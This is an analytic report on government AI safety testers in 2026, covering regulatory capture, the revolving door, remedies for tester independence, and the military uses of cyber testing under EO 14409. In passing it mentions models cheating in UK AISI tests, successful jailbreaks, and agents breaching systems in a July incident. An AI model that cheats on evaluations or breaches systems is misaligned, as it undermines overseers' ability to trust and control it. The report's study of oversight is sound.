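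Most of this expertise had little to do with testing AI. The NSA had employed mathematicians to study codes for decades before any government had an AI safety institute. The December emergency is good evidence for keeping specialists on the public payroll, but weaker evidence for hiring people who evaluate frontier models. In a crisis over an engineered virus, the equivalent experts would be biologists.

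Secrecy also caused problems. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people had to guess which systems were at risk until the Financial Times reported that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (relayed by Bloomingbit in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*). Officials might have prevented some of the alarm by ruling out the most widely feared possibilities themselves, but each algorithm they ruled out would also have narrowed an attacker's search.

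### Comparing the three cases

| | June directive | July breaches | December cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day from Amazon's warning to the shutdown, then 18 days to lift the controls | UK AISI took three days to notice its agents and about an hour to stop them; detailed US guidance came in October | NSA advice came three days before the companies' announcement |
| Public evidence | One company's report, whose importance Anthropic disputes | OpenAI's disclosure and UK AISI's detailed account of its own tests | The companies' statement and British confirmation, without the methods |
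| Proportionality | Worldwide shutdown with no known victim | Mostly voluntary measures after real intrusions | A faster move to existing standards |
| Allies | Lost access overnight | Little joint action on the public record | The US briefed Britain |

The US government acted fast enough in June, about a day after hearing of a problem, but there is no public sign that anyone first confirmed how serious the problem was. A competent tester could have done a quick check in hours, which might have saved weeks.

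Officials in December also had advantages unrelated to expertise. The weakness posed no immediate threat, so they had time, and the companies came forward voluntarily. In June the government was already in a bitter contract dispute with Anthropic, and some observers suspected that this influenced the order, though allies of the administration denied it. Differences in staff expertise therefore can't fully explain why the response was calmer and less harsh in December than in June.

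All three cases are mainly about computer security, where the United States and Britain have unusually strong agencies. They show little about how either government would handle a model that helped someone make a pathogen, or how a country without such agencies would cope. The comparison also includes only cases that became public, so it would miss any case in 2026 where a government tester quietly persuaded a company to fix a dangerous model. The December case is only days old, so nobody knows yet whether the networks the NSA warned will move faster.

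The most useful missing evidence is what CAISI told Lutnick, if anything, before the letter of 12 June. Without it, nobody outside the government can say whether the United States lacked a competent opinion that day or had one and acted against it.

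## Do expert regulators come to see things as the industry does?

Some regulators do, but the evidence from finance and aviation is more mixed than complaints about regulatory capture suggest. Capture happens when a public body is steered toward the interests of the industry it oversees. Government AI testers look vulnerable to it because many used to work for the companies whose models they test, some will go back to those companies, and they usually need the companies' cooperation. Governments may therefore hire people who already partly believe the company claims they are meant to check.

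### Money, information and culture

Industry money rarely influences regulators through bribes, but an official may hope for a well-paid job in the industry, or an agency may depend on the industry for its budget. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak's chapter in the collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), describes an American bank regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, that was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and seemed to attract them by promising lax regulation. Companies can also influence regulators through threats. UK AISI charges developers no fees, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop sharing models with it.

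A regulator can also act in good faith and still be misled, because it sees only what the company shows it and can't check the rest. In-house expertise is supposed to solve this problem, but a company can give experts more material than they can review. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who points out that American agencies must consider everything that interest groups submit, so the groups can overwhelm them with complex documents. Long safety reports could do the same to a small AI office.

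Kwak is more interested in a third kind of influence, cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's view without being rewarded or misinformed. It works through identity, status and relationships.

People trust members of their own group more, even when the groups are random. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than others. Kwak tells a story from 2010 about staff of a new American consumer protection agency who visited a large financial institution. An executive there mistook an employee of the institution's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

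People also defer to those with high status. In another experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz. The labels were in fact assigned more or less at random, but other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. A bank regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that Nobel laureates supported.

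Relationships matter because regulators find it unpleasant to harm people they will soon see again. Industry has an advantage because it can afford to keep meeting with them. Early in 2011, the head of the American derivatives regulator said that over 90 percent of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest when regulators resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, when the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and when the questions are technical and the right policy is unclear. Frontier AI meets all these conditions. Government testers and the companies' researchers have similar training and have sometimes been colleagues. The companies say they will cure diseases, and they pay many times what governments pay.

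### What would count as proof?

Cultural capture is hard to prove, as Kwak acknowledges in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Bank regulators may have favoured deregulation because they admired bankers, because they found the economic arguments convincing, or because they worked for politicians who had campaigned on it.

The editors of the 2014 collection think that people diagnose capture far too easily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide:

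- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Much of the best-known evidence fails this test. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the older it got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter.

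Carpenter and Moss's standard also excludes some of what Kwak describes. If a tester picked up a company's assumptions while working there, and nobody at the company planned it, this wouldn't count as capture, but the test results would be just as skewed. The standard seems right for accusing a company of wrongdoing but too strict for deciding whether to take precautions.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation is worse than it should be but still better than none, so the sensible response is to repair the regulation. They distinguish capture in which an industry uses rules to keep competitors out from "corrosive" capture, in which it weakens the rules.

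Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is to look at the relevant statute. This is hard to apply to AI testing because neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart has a statute that sets out its task. If either were lenient with a developer, critics would have little to compare its conduct with. A short law setting out what the testers should examine and publish would make capture easier to detect, even if it gave them no new powers.

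### Deference at the New York Fed

In spring 2009, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Eight senior staff members helped him. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the team felt free to be blunt because the report was meant to stay internal.

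Beim found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Employees were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the habit of seeking consensus weakened their findings. One interviewee described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

The report is unusually candid, but it relies on interviews conducted just after a disaster, when everyone was looking for a cause, and it doesn't include a tougher supervisor for comparison. It also describes two problems that are easy to confuse. Examiners may say nothing because they have come to trust the bank, or they may see the danger but stay silent because a manager would object. Hiring more independent-minded experts would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

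The New York Fed had already hired Beim in 1997 to improve its bank examinations. He recommended learning more about the banks' businesses and monitoring them continuously instead of once a year. This was reasonable advice, but continuous monitoring also keeps examiners in regular contact with the bankers. The evaluators whom Dario Amodei wants to embed in AI companies would face the same difficulty. They would learn far more than visitors could, but they would also regularly spend time with the people they were checking.

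The New York Fed's *Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) reports that the bank's supervision group was growing by 18.2 percent, or 96.5 posts, after the crisis. Many recruits had valuable industry experience, but the memo warns that such people can take time to develop "a supervisory perspective".

### Does the revolving door make regulators lenient?

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between regulators and the firms they regulate. A regulator who wants a job in the industry might go easy on it, or be tough on it to show off their skills. Researchers have tested both ideas in finance.

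deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The published version, *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, follows the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the prospect of a private job went with more aggressive enforcement, although the researchers also found some signs of lawyers currying favour.

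*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a professional networking site to trace 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them moved to the private sector in periods of strict enforcement, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators traded leniency for jobs. The researchers suggest that banks hire people who understand the rules, which could tempt regulators to favour complicated rules. An AI tester might similarly prefer an elaborate evaluation that only a few people know how to run, which would waste money but wouldn't hide a dangerous model.

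Another study, *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), looked at what happens to financial firms that hire former regulators, using data on executives from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after such a hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of the average, which suggests that the firm had become safer. The study found little evidence of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after the hire. But it counts only publicly disclosed enforcement, whereas AI testers exert most of their influence in private conversations with developers. Lucca and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their aggregate figures can't rule out favours in individual cases.

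Regulators' past jobs in industry look more worrying than the jobs they might take later. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* summarises a 2026 study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee of the SEC staff who review companies' accounts. A reviewer who used to work for Deloitte, for example, is less likely to notice an error in accounts that Deloitte audited, even without a financial stake or a continuing relationship with the firm. The bias fades over several years in the job.

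That result is close to what Kwak means by cultural capture, and it shows that researchers can sometimes measure it. It also suggests a problem with the "tour of duty" that many AI testers serve. Someone who joins UK AISI from OpenAI for two years may leave before their loyalty to OpenAI has faded.

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive, and *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) argues that the revolving door takes different forms and that its effects depend on context. One important difference is that a lawyer can impress a future employer by winning a case in public, while an AI tester whose best work is secret has less opportunity to do so.

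### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft partly through Boeing employees it authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

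The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but neither they nor Boeing told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

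The 737 MAX case mainly shows the danger of depending on a company for information and on people whose careers it controls. Career pressure is enough to explain why an employee might not report the employer. But the committee also found that on other safety questions the FAA's own engineers had seen problems and their managers had overruled them in Boeing's favour, much as examiners at the New York Fed had kept quiet to avoid contradicting their managers.

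### Has the industry captured the AI testers?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) was the first systematic study of capture in American AI policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for it. Fifteen said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. These were opinions about how influence works, and the interviews took place when government testing had barely begun. Still, the experts mainly feared weak rules or none, which describes American policy since then quite well.

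The best-documented later episode concerns the drafting of EO 14409, the June 2026 order on cyber testing, and didn't involve the testers. An early draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. President Trump rejected it, saying he feared it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center, citing media reports, says that the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, was instrumental in delaying the order and dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is suspicious, but capture is unproven. Policy moved in a direction developers would like, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the change. And people can reasonably disagree about whether a longer review serves the public, since it also delays defenders' access to useful security tools.

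Pressure from above could also affect what testers report. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

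Published findings are a more direct test, and some look deferential to industry. The American centre's focus on Chinese models could mean that its staff identify with American companies, or only that their superiors wanted to know about China. UK AISI presented its GPT-6.2 Astra result as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Using a company's scale makes results easy to compare but also lets the company decide what counts as dangerous.

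There is better evidence of independence. UK AISI has reported its successful jailbreaks, how often models cheated and what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in the July incident. The American centre reported DeepSeek V4's price advantage. A thoroughly captured body would have withheld at least some of these findings.

A report that a model can break into a hardened network is alarming, but it also advertises the model's power, so the developer may not mind it. Reports of failed safeguards are stronger evidence of the testers' independence because they only embarrass the developer. There is still no public case of a government tester opposing a launch that a major American developer wanted, so nobody can yet know how the testers would behave when a company had a lot to lose.

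### Whose assumptions do the experts share?

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government as a remedy for regulatory capture. Kwak's account gives a good reason for this, which is that the less able an agency is to judge a complex question, the more its officials rely on people they trust and admire. A minister without staff who can test AI models can judge a company by little except its reputation and its chief executive's confidence.

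A critic can answer that experts bring assumptions with them. Someone who spent five years at a frontier company may assume that development will continue and that their job is to make it safer. They may respond to a frightening result by suggesting a better safeguard when an outsider would suggest stopping. They may also worry about the dangers that companies talk about, such as biological weapons, and neglect others, such as job losses or surveillance. People who want a pause have the most reason to fear this, because the experts' advice could be technically correct and still leave out the option they favour.

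A tester's sympathy with the industry can hardly change a finding about whether a model gained control of a simulated network, but it can greatly affect a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are good enough for release. The risk of cultural capture will therefore grow if governments move from measuring what models can do to approving them, as Amodei and others want.

Some people worry about the opposite bias, that the testers share safety advocates' outlook and will exaggerate the danger. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can capture a regulator too. Kwak notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency attracts people who want to protect the environment, which may help it resist polluters but has also led critics to say that environmental groups control it. AI testing has had a similar dispute. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to the expected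 appointment of Paul Christiano because of his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction.

This worry has some basis, since someone who doubts that AI is dangerous is unlikely to take a large pay cut to test for danger. But UK AISI has also published reassuring findings, such as that models struggle to design plasmids. The two supposed biases are also hard to separate, because many safety advocates work at AI companies. A tester who used to work on Anthropic's safety team might be too trusting of Anthropic's methods and too worried about AI in general.

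Sacks makes a different accusation, that developers' own safety proposals are an attempt at regulatory capture. In this view, large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, an idea with a long history in economics. If a compulsory evaluation cost $5 million, for example, it would take 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and 10 percent of the revenue of one earning $50 million.

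But an unequal burden doesn't prove an intention to exclude competitors. Carpenter and Moss make this point about a 1987 study by the economists Bartel and Thomas, who found that workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and concluded that large firms were using the rules against them. The burden could equally have been a side effect. An unequal burden wouldn't prove intent in Amodei's plan either, and because Congress hasn't adopted the plan, it could at most be attempted capture. Some of it would also hurt Anthropic, since the proposed speed limit on self-improvement would slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome, as does a venture capitalist, but motive alone isn't proof against either of them.

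Sacks's charge fits some proposals better than others. Testing requirements that applied to even the smallest developers would deserve suspicion, though exempting small companies would remove much of it. OpenAI's proposed federal override of state laws raises the other danger, corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal bank regulators who overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. OpenAI's version would weaken regulation if the federal rules turned out to be less strict than the state laws they replaced.

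### What would keep testers independent, and at what cost?

| Remedy | What it guards against | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Favours for a future employer | High, unless the government pays people during it |
| Financial disclosure | Hidden stakes in a developer | Low, but forced sales can be very costly |
| Mixed professional backgrounds | Shared assumptions | Lower salaries, more training |
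| Published methods | Quiet leniency | None, and may attract researchers |
| Rival assessors | One team's blind spots | More demand for the same few people |
| Mandatory access | Threats to withhold models | None |

A cooling-off period stops officials from taking certain jobs, or from lobbying their old agency, for some time after they leave. US law mostly restricts the lobbying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. A tester could therefore leave CAISI to build models at OpenAI, as long as they didn't lobby their former colleagues. Some bank supervisors face a stricter rule. For a year after leaving, they can't accept any pay from a bank they supervised, according to a passage quoted by Cochrane (2014). PBS reports that Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted to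 ban regulators for life from working for institutions they had regulated.

Some officials seem to hold their pay down to avoid revolving-door restrictions and keep their career options open. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found salaries clustered just below the level at which the restrictions apply. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) found the same pattern among congressional staff.

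The effects on recruitment and leniency seem small across the federal government. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the payroll study, estimates that tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of people willing to work in the public sector by only 0.14 percent, and that removing all restrictions would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient. But few federal employees give up as much pay as an AI tester does. Someone who could earn $2 million a year at a company gives up about $3.6 million by spending two years on UK AISI's maximum salary. A one-year ban would increase that loss by half, or another $1.8 million, if they earned about the same as their UK AISI salary elsewhere in the meantime.

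The government could pay people during the ban instead. If 100 testers stayed two years on average, 50 would leave each year. If half of those went to companies whose models they had tested, paying each of them the maximum salary for a year would cost about £3.6 million, or 6 percent of a £60 million budget. This is affordable, but many researchers would dislike spending a year away from frontier work. A shorter ban that covered only senior testers would deter fewer recruits. No ban would address loyalty to a past employer, for which the evidence is stronger.

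Financial disclosure requires recruits to give up some privacy and little else. Making them sell their shares can cost them a lot of money, as it did Ian Hogarth. A less strict rule would let them keep the shares but bar them from working on that company's models. The rule would have to cover competitors' models too, because someone who owns part of Anthropic gains if the government blocks OpenAI's next release. A recruit with a large stake in one frontier company would then have few closed models left to test.

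Hiring people from different professions addresses shared assumptions more directly. Aviation investigators, auditors and biosecurity specialists mostly earn less than AI researchers, so they are cheaper to recruit, but they need training and might be less able to draw out a model's capabilities. Kwak also suggests appointing an official devil's advocate to argue against the agency's view. Longer careers would also help if AI testers' old loyalties fade as those of the SEC's reviewers did, but experience in bank regulation suggests that keeping staff is hard. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 percent of Americans who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

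Publishing test methods lets outsiders spot lenient testing. It probably also makes recruitment easier, because academics like to publish. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. AI testers have to keep more secret, partly because some biological tests are dangerous in themselves. Openness achieves little if officials ignore criticism. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Kwak recalls that prominent officials criticised Rajan strongly and policy didn't change.

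A rival team can repeat some of the work. An institute could start with little effort by removing the developer's name from a sample of its own transcripts and having a second person grade them. If former OpenAI staff consistently graded OpenAI's models more leniently than their colleagues did, the institute would have evidence of bias and could reassign people. A fully separate team would be more independent but would compete for the same scarce testers. If both teams hired from the same companies, they might agree because they shared a mistaken assumption. Kwak discusses giving a non-governmental organisation full access to the regulatory process, which would bring in people with different loyalties without adding to the government's payroll.

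Mandatory access would stop developers from punishing a critical tester by withholding their next model. It wouldn't put off recruits and might attract some, since testers could count on seeing the best models. But the FAA already had legal authority over Boeing and still didn't hear about the ten-second test. A right of access therefore needs to come with a requirement that developers report bad results without being asked, and penalties for hiding them.

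None of these remedies deals with managers who overrule their own experts, which happened at the FAA and may well have happened at the New York Fed. An institute could let testers record a dissent in writing and require its director to send every dissent about a frontier model to the legislature, in secret if necessary. This would make it harder for a director to suppress an inconvenient finding and would probably appeal to researchers who take a pay cut to be heard.

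## Does safety testing end up serving military competition?

Safety testing can end up serving military competition, and the risk is greater in the United States than in Britain. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the American threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, also breaks into foreign networks. Britain's main testers work in a civilian institute, although they have close ties to intelligence bodies. There is no public proof in either country that a safety test has led directly to a military operation, but most of the evidence would be secret.

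### How a safety test can help a military

A test of a dangerous ability also measures how useful that ability would be to an attacker. When UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened network for a median cost of $168, defenders and military cyber units both learned how cheap attacks had become. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the new American tests as gauging models' "offensive capabilities".

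Testers also need versions of models that a military would want. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, models with reduced guardrails. The tools testers write to get the most out of a model would also help an attacker.

Some tests are much more useful to a military than others. States routinely hack each other, so their militaries can readily use the results of cyber tests. Britain and the United States have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so their armed forces could lawfully do little with a finding that a model helps people make pathogens. Tests for loss of control fall in between, since militaries also want AI agents that stay within their instructions. A government that narrows its testing to cyber-security therefore keeps the tests with the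 most military value.

A cyber test may also uncover an unknown flaw in real software. The government can report it to the maker or keep it secret for use in its own attacks. The NSA kept one Windows flaw secret for years, until someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

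Safety testing can also come to serve military competition more slowly. Classification hides results from outsiders who might notice that testers had changed their purpose. A defence agency can offer specialists more computing power and steadier funding than a small civilian office, so staff and tools may move there. In the United States, outsiders can't tell how far this has gone, because CAISI's $10 million budget is public but the NSA's is secret.

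Militaries don't need safety institutes to get AI, however. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA is experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* describes the use as offensive. The NSA reached its own arrangement with Anthropic, so closing the civilian testing centre would probably have made little difference to its access.

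Early access for testing gives a government some advantage, but perhaps a small one. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI has estimated, a 30-day head start gives the government a model that can complete tasks about 16 percent longer. The advantage would be much larger if, during that month, the model found software flaws that nobody else knew about and the government kept them secret.

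### What changed when Britain renamed its institute?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the government for explicitly cutting bias from the remit.

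People can lose jobs or benefits because of bias in AI systems, so this was a real loss. But the institute had never published much work on bias, and it kept all its original subjects, including cyber-attacks and safeguards. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, which was mostly true.

The institute has since also worked on subjects with little military value. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its 2025 Trends Report covered political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. This work makes it less likely that the new name was a cover for weapons work.

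The renaming did come with closer links to defence. The government announced that the institute would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and run a criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

Some of these links predate the institute's new name. The director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the advisory board of the institute's predecessor in 2023. GCHQ also helps run the National Cyber Force, which carries out operations against adversaries' networks. A result the institute shares with the NCSC for defensive reasons could therefore reach people who plan attacks through closely linked organisations. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and no published rule that would prevent it.

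### Who decides under EO 14409?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the NSA a much more central role than any British intelligence agency has. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), links cyber-security to "our global AI dominance". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

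The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The director of the NSA makes the final determination in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Department of War representatives. NIST isn't on this list.

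The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director determines. Read literally, the sentence refers only to the threshold. Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists take it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold, and most people seem to understand the order this way.

A developer can then choose to do any of the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered model
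- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the cyber-security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may get it even later. The order also bars the use of this section to create a mandatory licence for new models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls the arrangement an "early look".

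In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, points out that a developer can decline to join the programme but can't stop the NSA from labelling its model as covered. The NSA applies the label using a secret benchmark that the developer can't contest. The label could affect sales if customers take it as a sign of danger or quality.

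Competition with China clearly influenced the order. When Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day review, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that, according to Breaking Defense. David Sacks said that 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases. A review that can't delay releases may still give defenders warning, but it does little for people who want a pause.

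Other parts of the order are defensive. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber-security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives. Those limits matter because they could allow the NSA to test a model but forbid it to use the same copy against a foreign network. The order leaves the details to a separate framework, which the White House has not published.

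### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the finished version with a group of companies on 4 August.

People briefed on those meetings described some of the contents to Axios. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. Officials from several parts of government review the model together, and during the review it stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that the review may restrict the developer's own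 staff from using the model. This would be useful for safety, since companies often use new models internally long before release.

Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows what the public will get, but it leaves little time to fix anything.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Early testing matters most for these models because nobody can recall them after release. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the day officials briefed the companies, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". The exclusion makes sense for a government that wants American models to spread faster than Chinese ones.

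A less suspicious explanation for leaving out open models is that a voluntary scheme could never have covered the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the consultant Joseph Hoefer saying that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for them. This doesn't explain why the scheme also leaves out American open models, whose developers might well have agreed to take part. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that officials were thinking about including open models.

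Several groups have tried to get the framework released, including the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, without congressional oversight. This claim goes further than the order's text, which forbids compulsory licensing, but companies that remember the June shutdown of Anthropic's models may not feel free to refuse.

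The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of them:

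| Withheld records | Pages | Government's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cyber-security information law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same information law, confidential business information |

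The government has good reason to withhold the names of trusted partners, because spies could use a list of organisations with early access to powerful hacking tools. Withholding the whole framework is harder to defend, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official seemed to treat the framework as unclassified, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the government classified the framework later or the official was being imprecise. In the case documents, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

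Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, sensibly suggests in The Daily Signal's report that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A developer could train a model to do well on published test questions, but publishing a rule that stops the NSA from using submitted models in operations would not help anyone cheat.

Even some critics of the secrecy appeal to competition with China. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signatories include the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, calls for the framework's publication partly so that the government can keep "its lead over China in the AI race". This argument may be a tactic for persuading the administration, but it also shows how hard it has become in Washington to argue for safety testing without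 mentioning the race.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed EO 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

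The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The White House told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) had described spy agencies and the Commerce Department as at odds over testing, and some officials thought the order gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing. The halt might therefore have been partly a way to settle who should do the work.

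Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign states might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies, and that CAISI had become a trusted resource for leading developers. He asked the administration to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

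Budd also argued for openness on competitive grounds, since CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown businesses how Chinese models compared with American ones and warned them about security flaws. On this view, publishing test results is a way to compete. The halt wasn't complete, since CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. If the centre keeps publishing about Chinese models but not American ones, its public work will look more like competition than safety, whatever its staff are doing in private.

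### The June memorandum on national security

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the new memorandum put speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. Defense One reports that NSPM-11 directs agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay.

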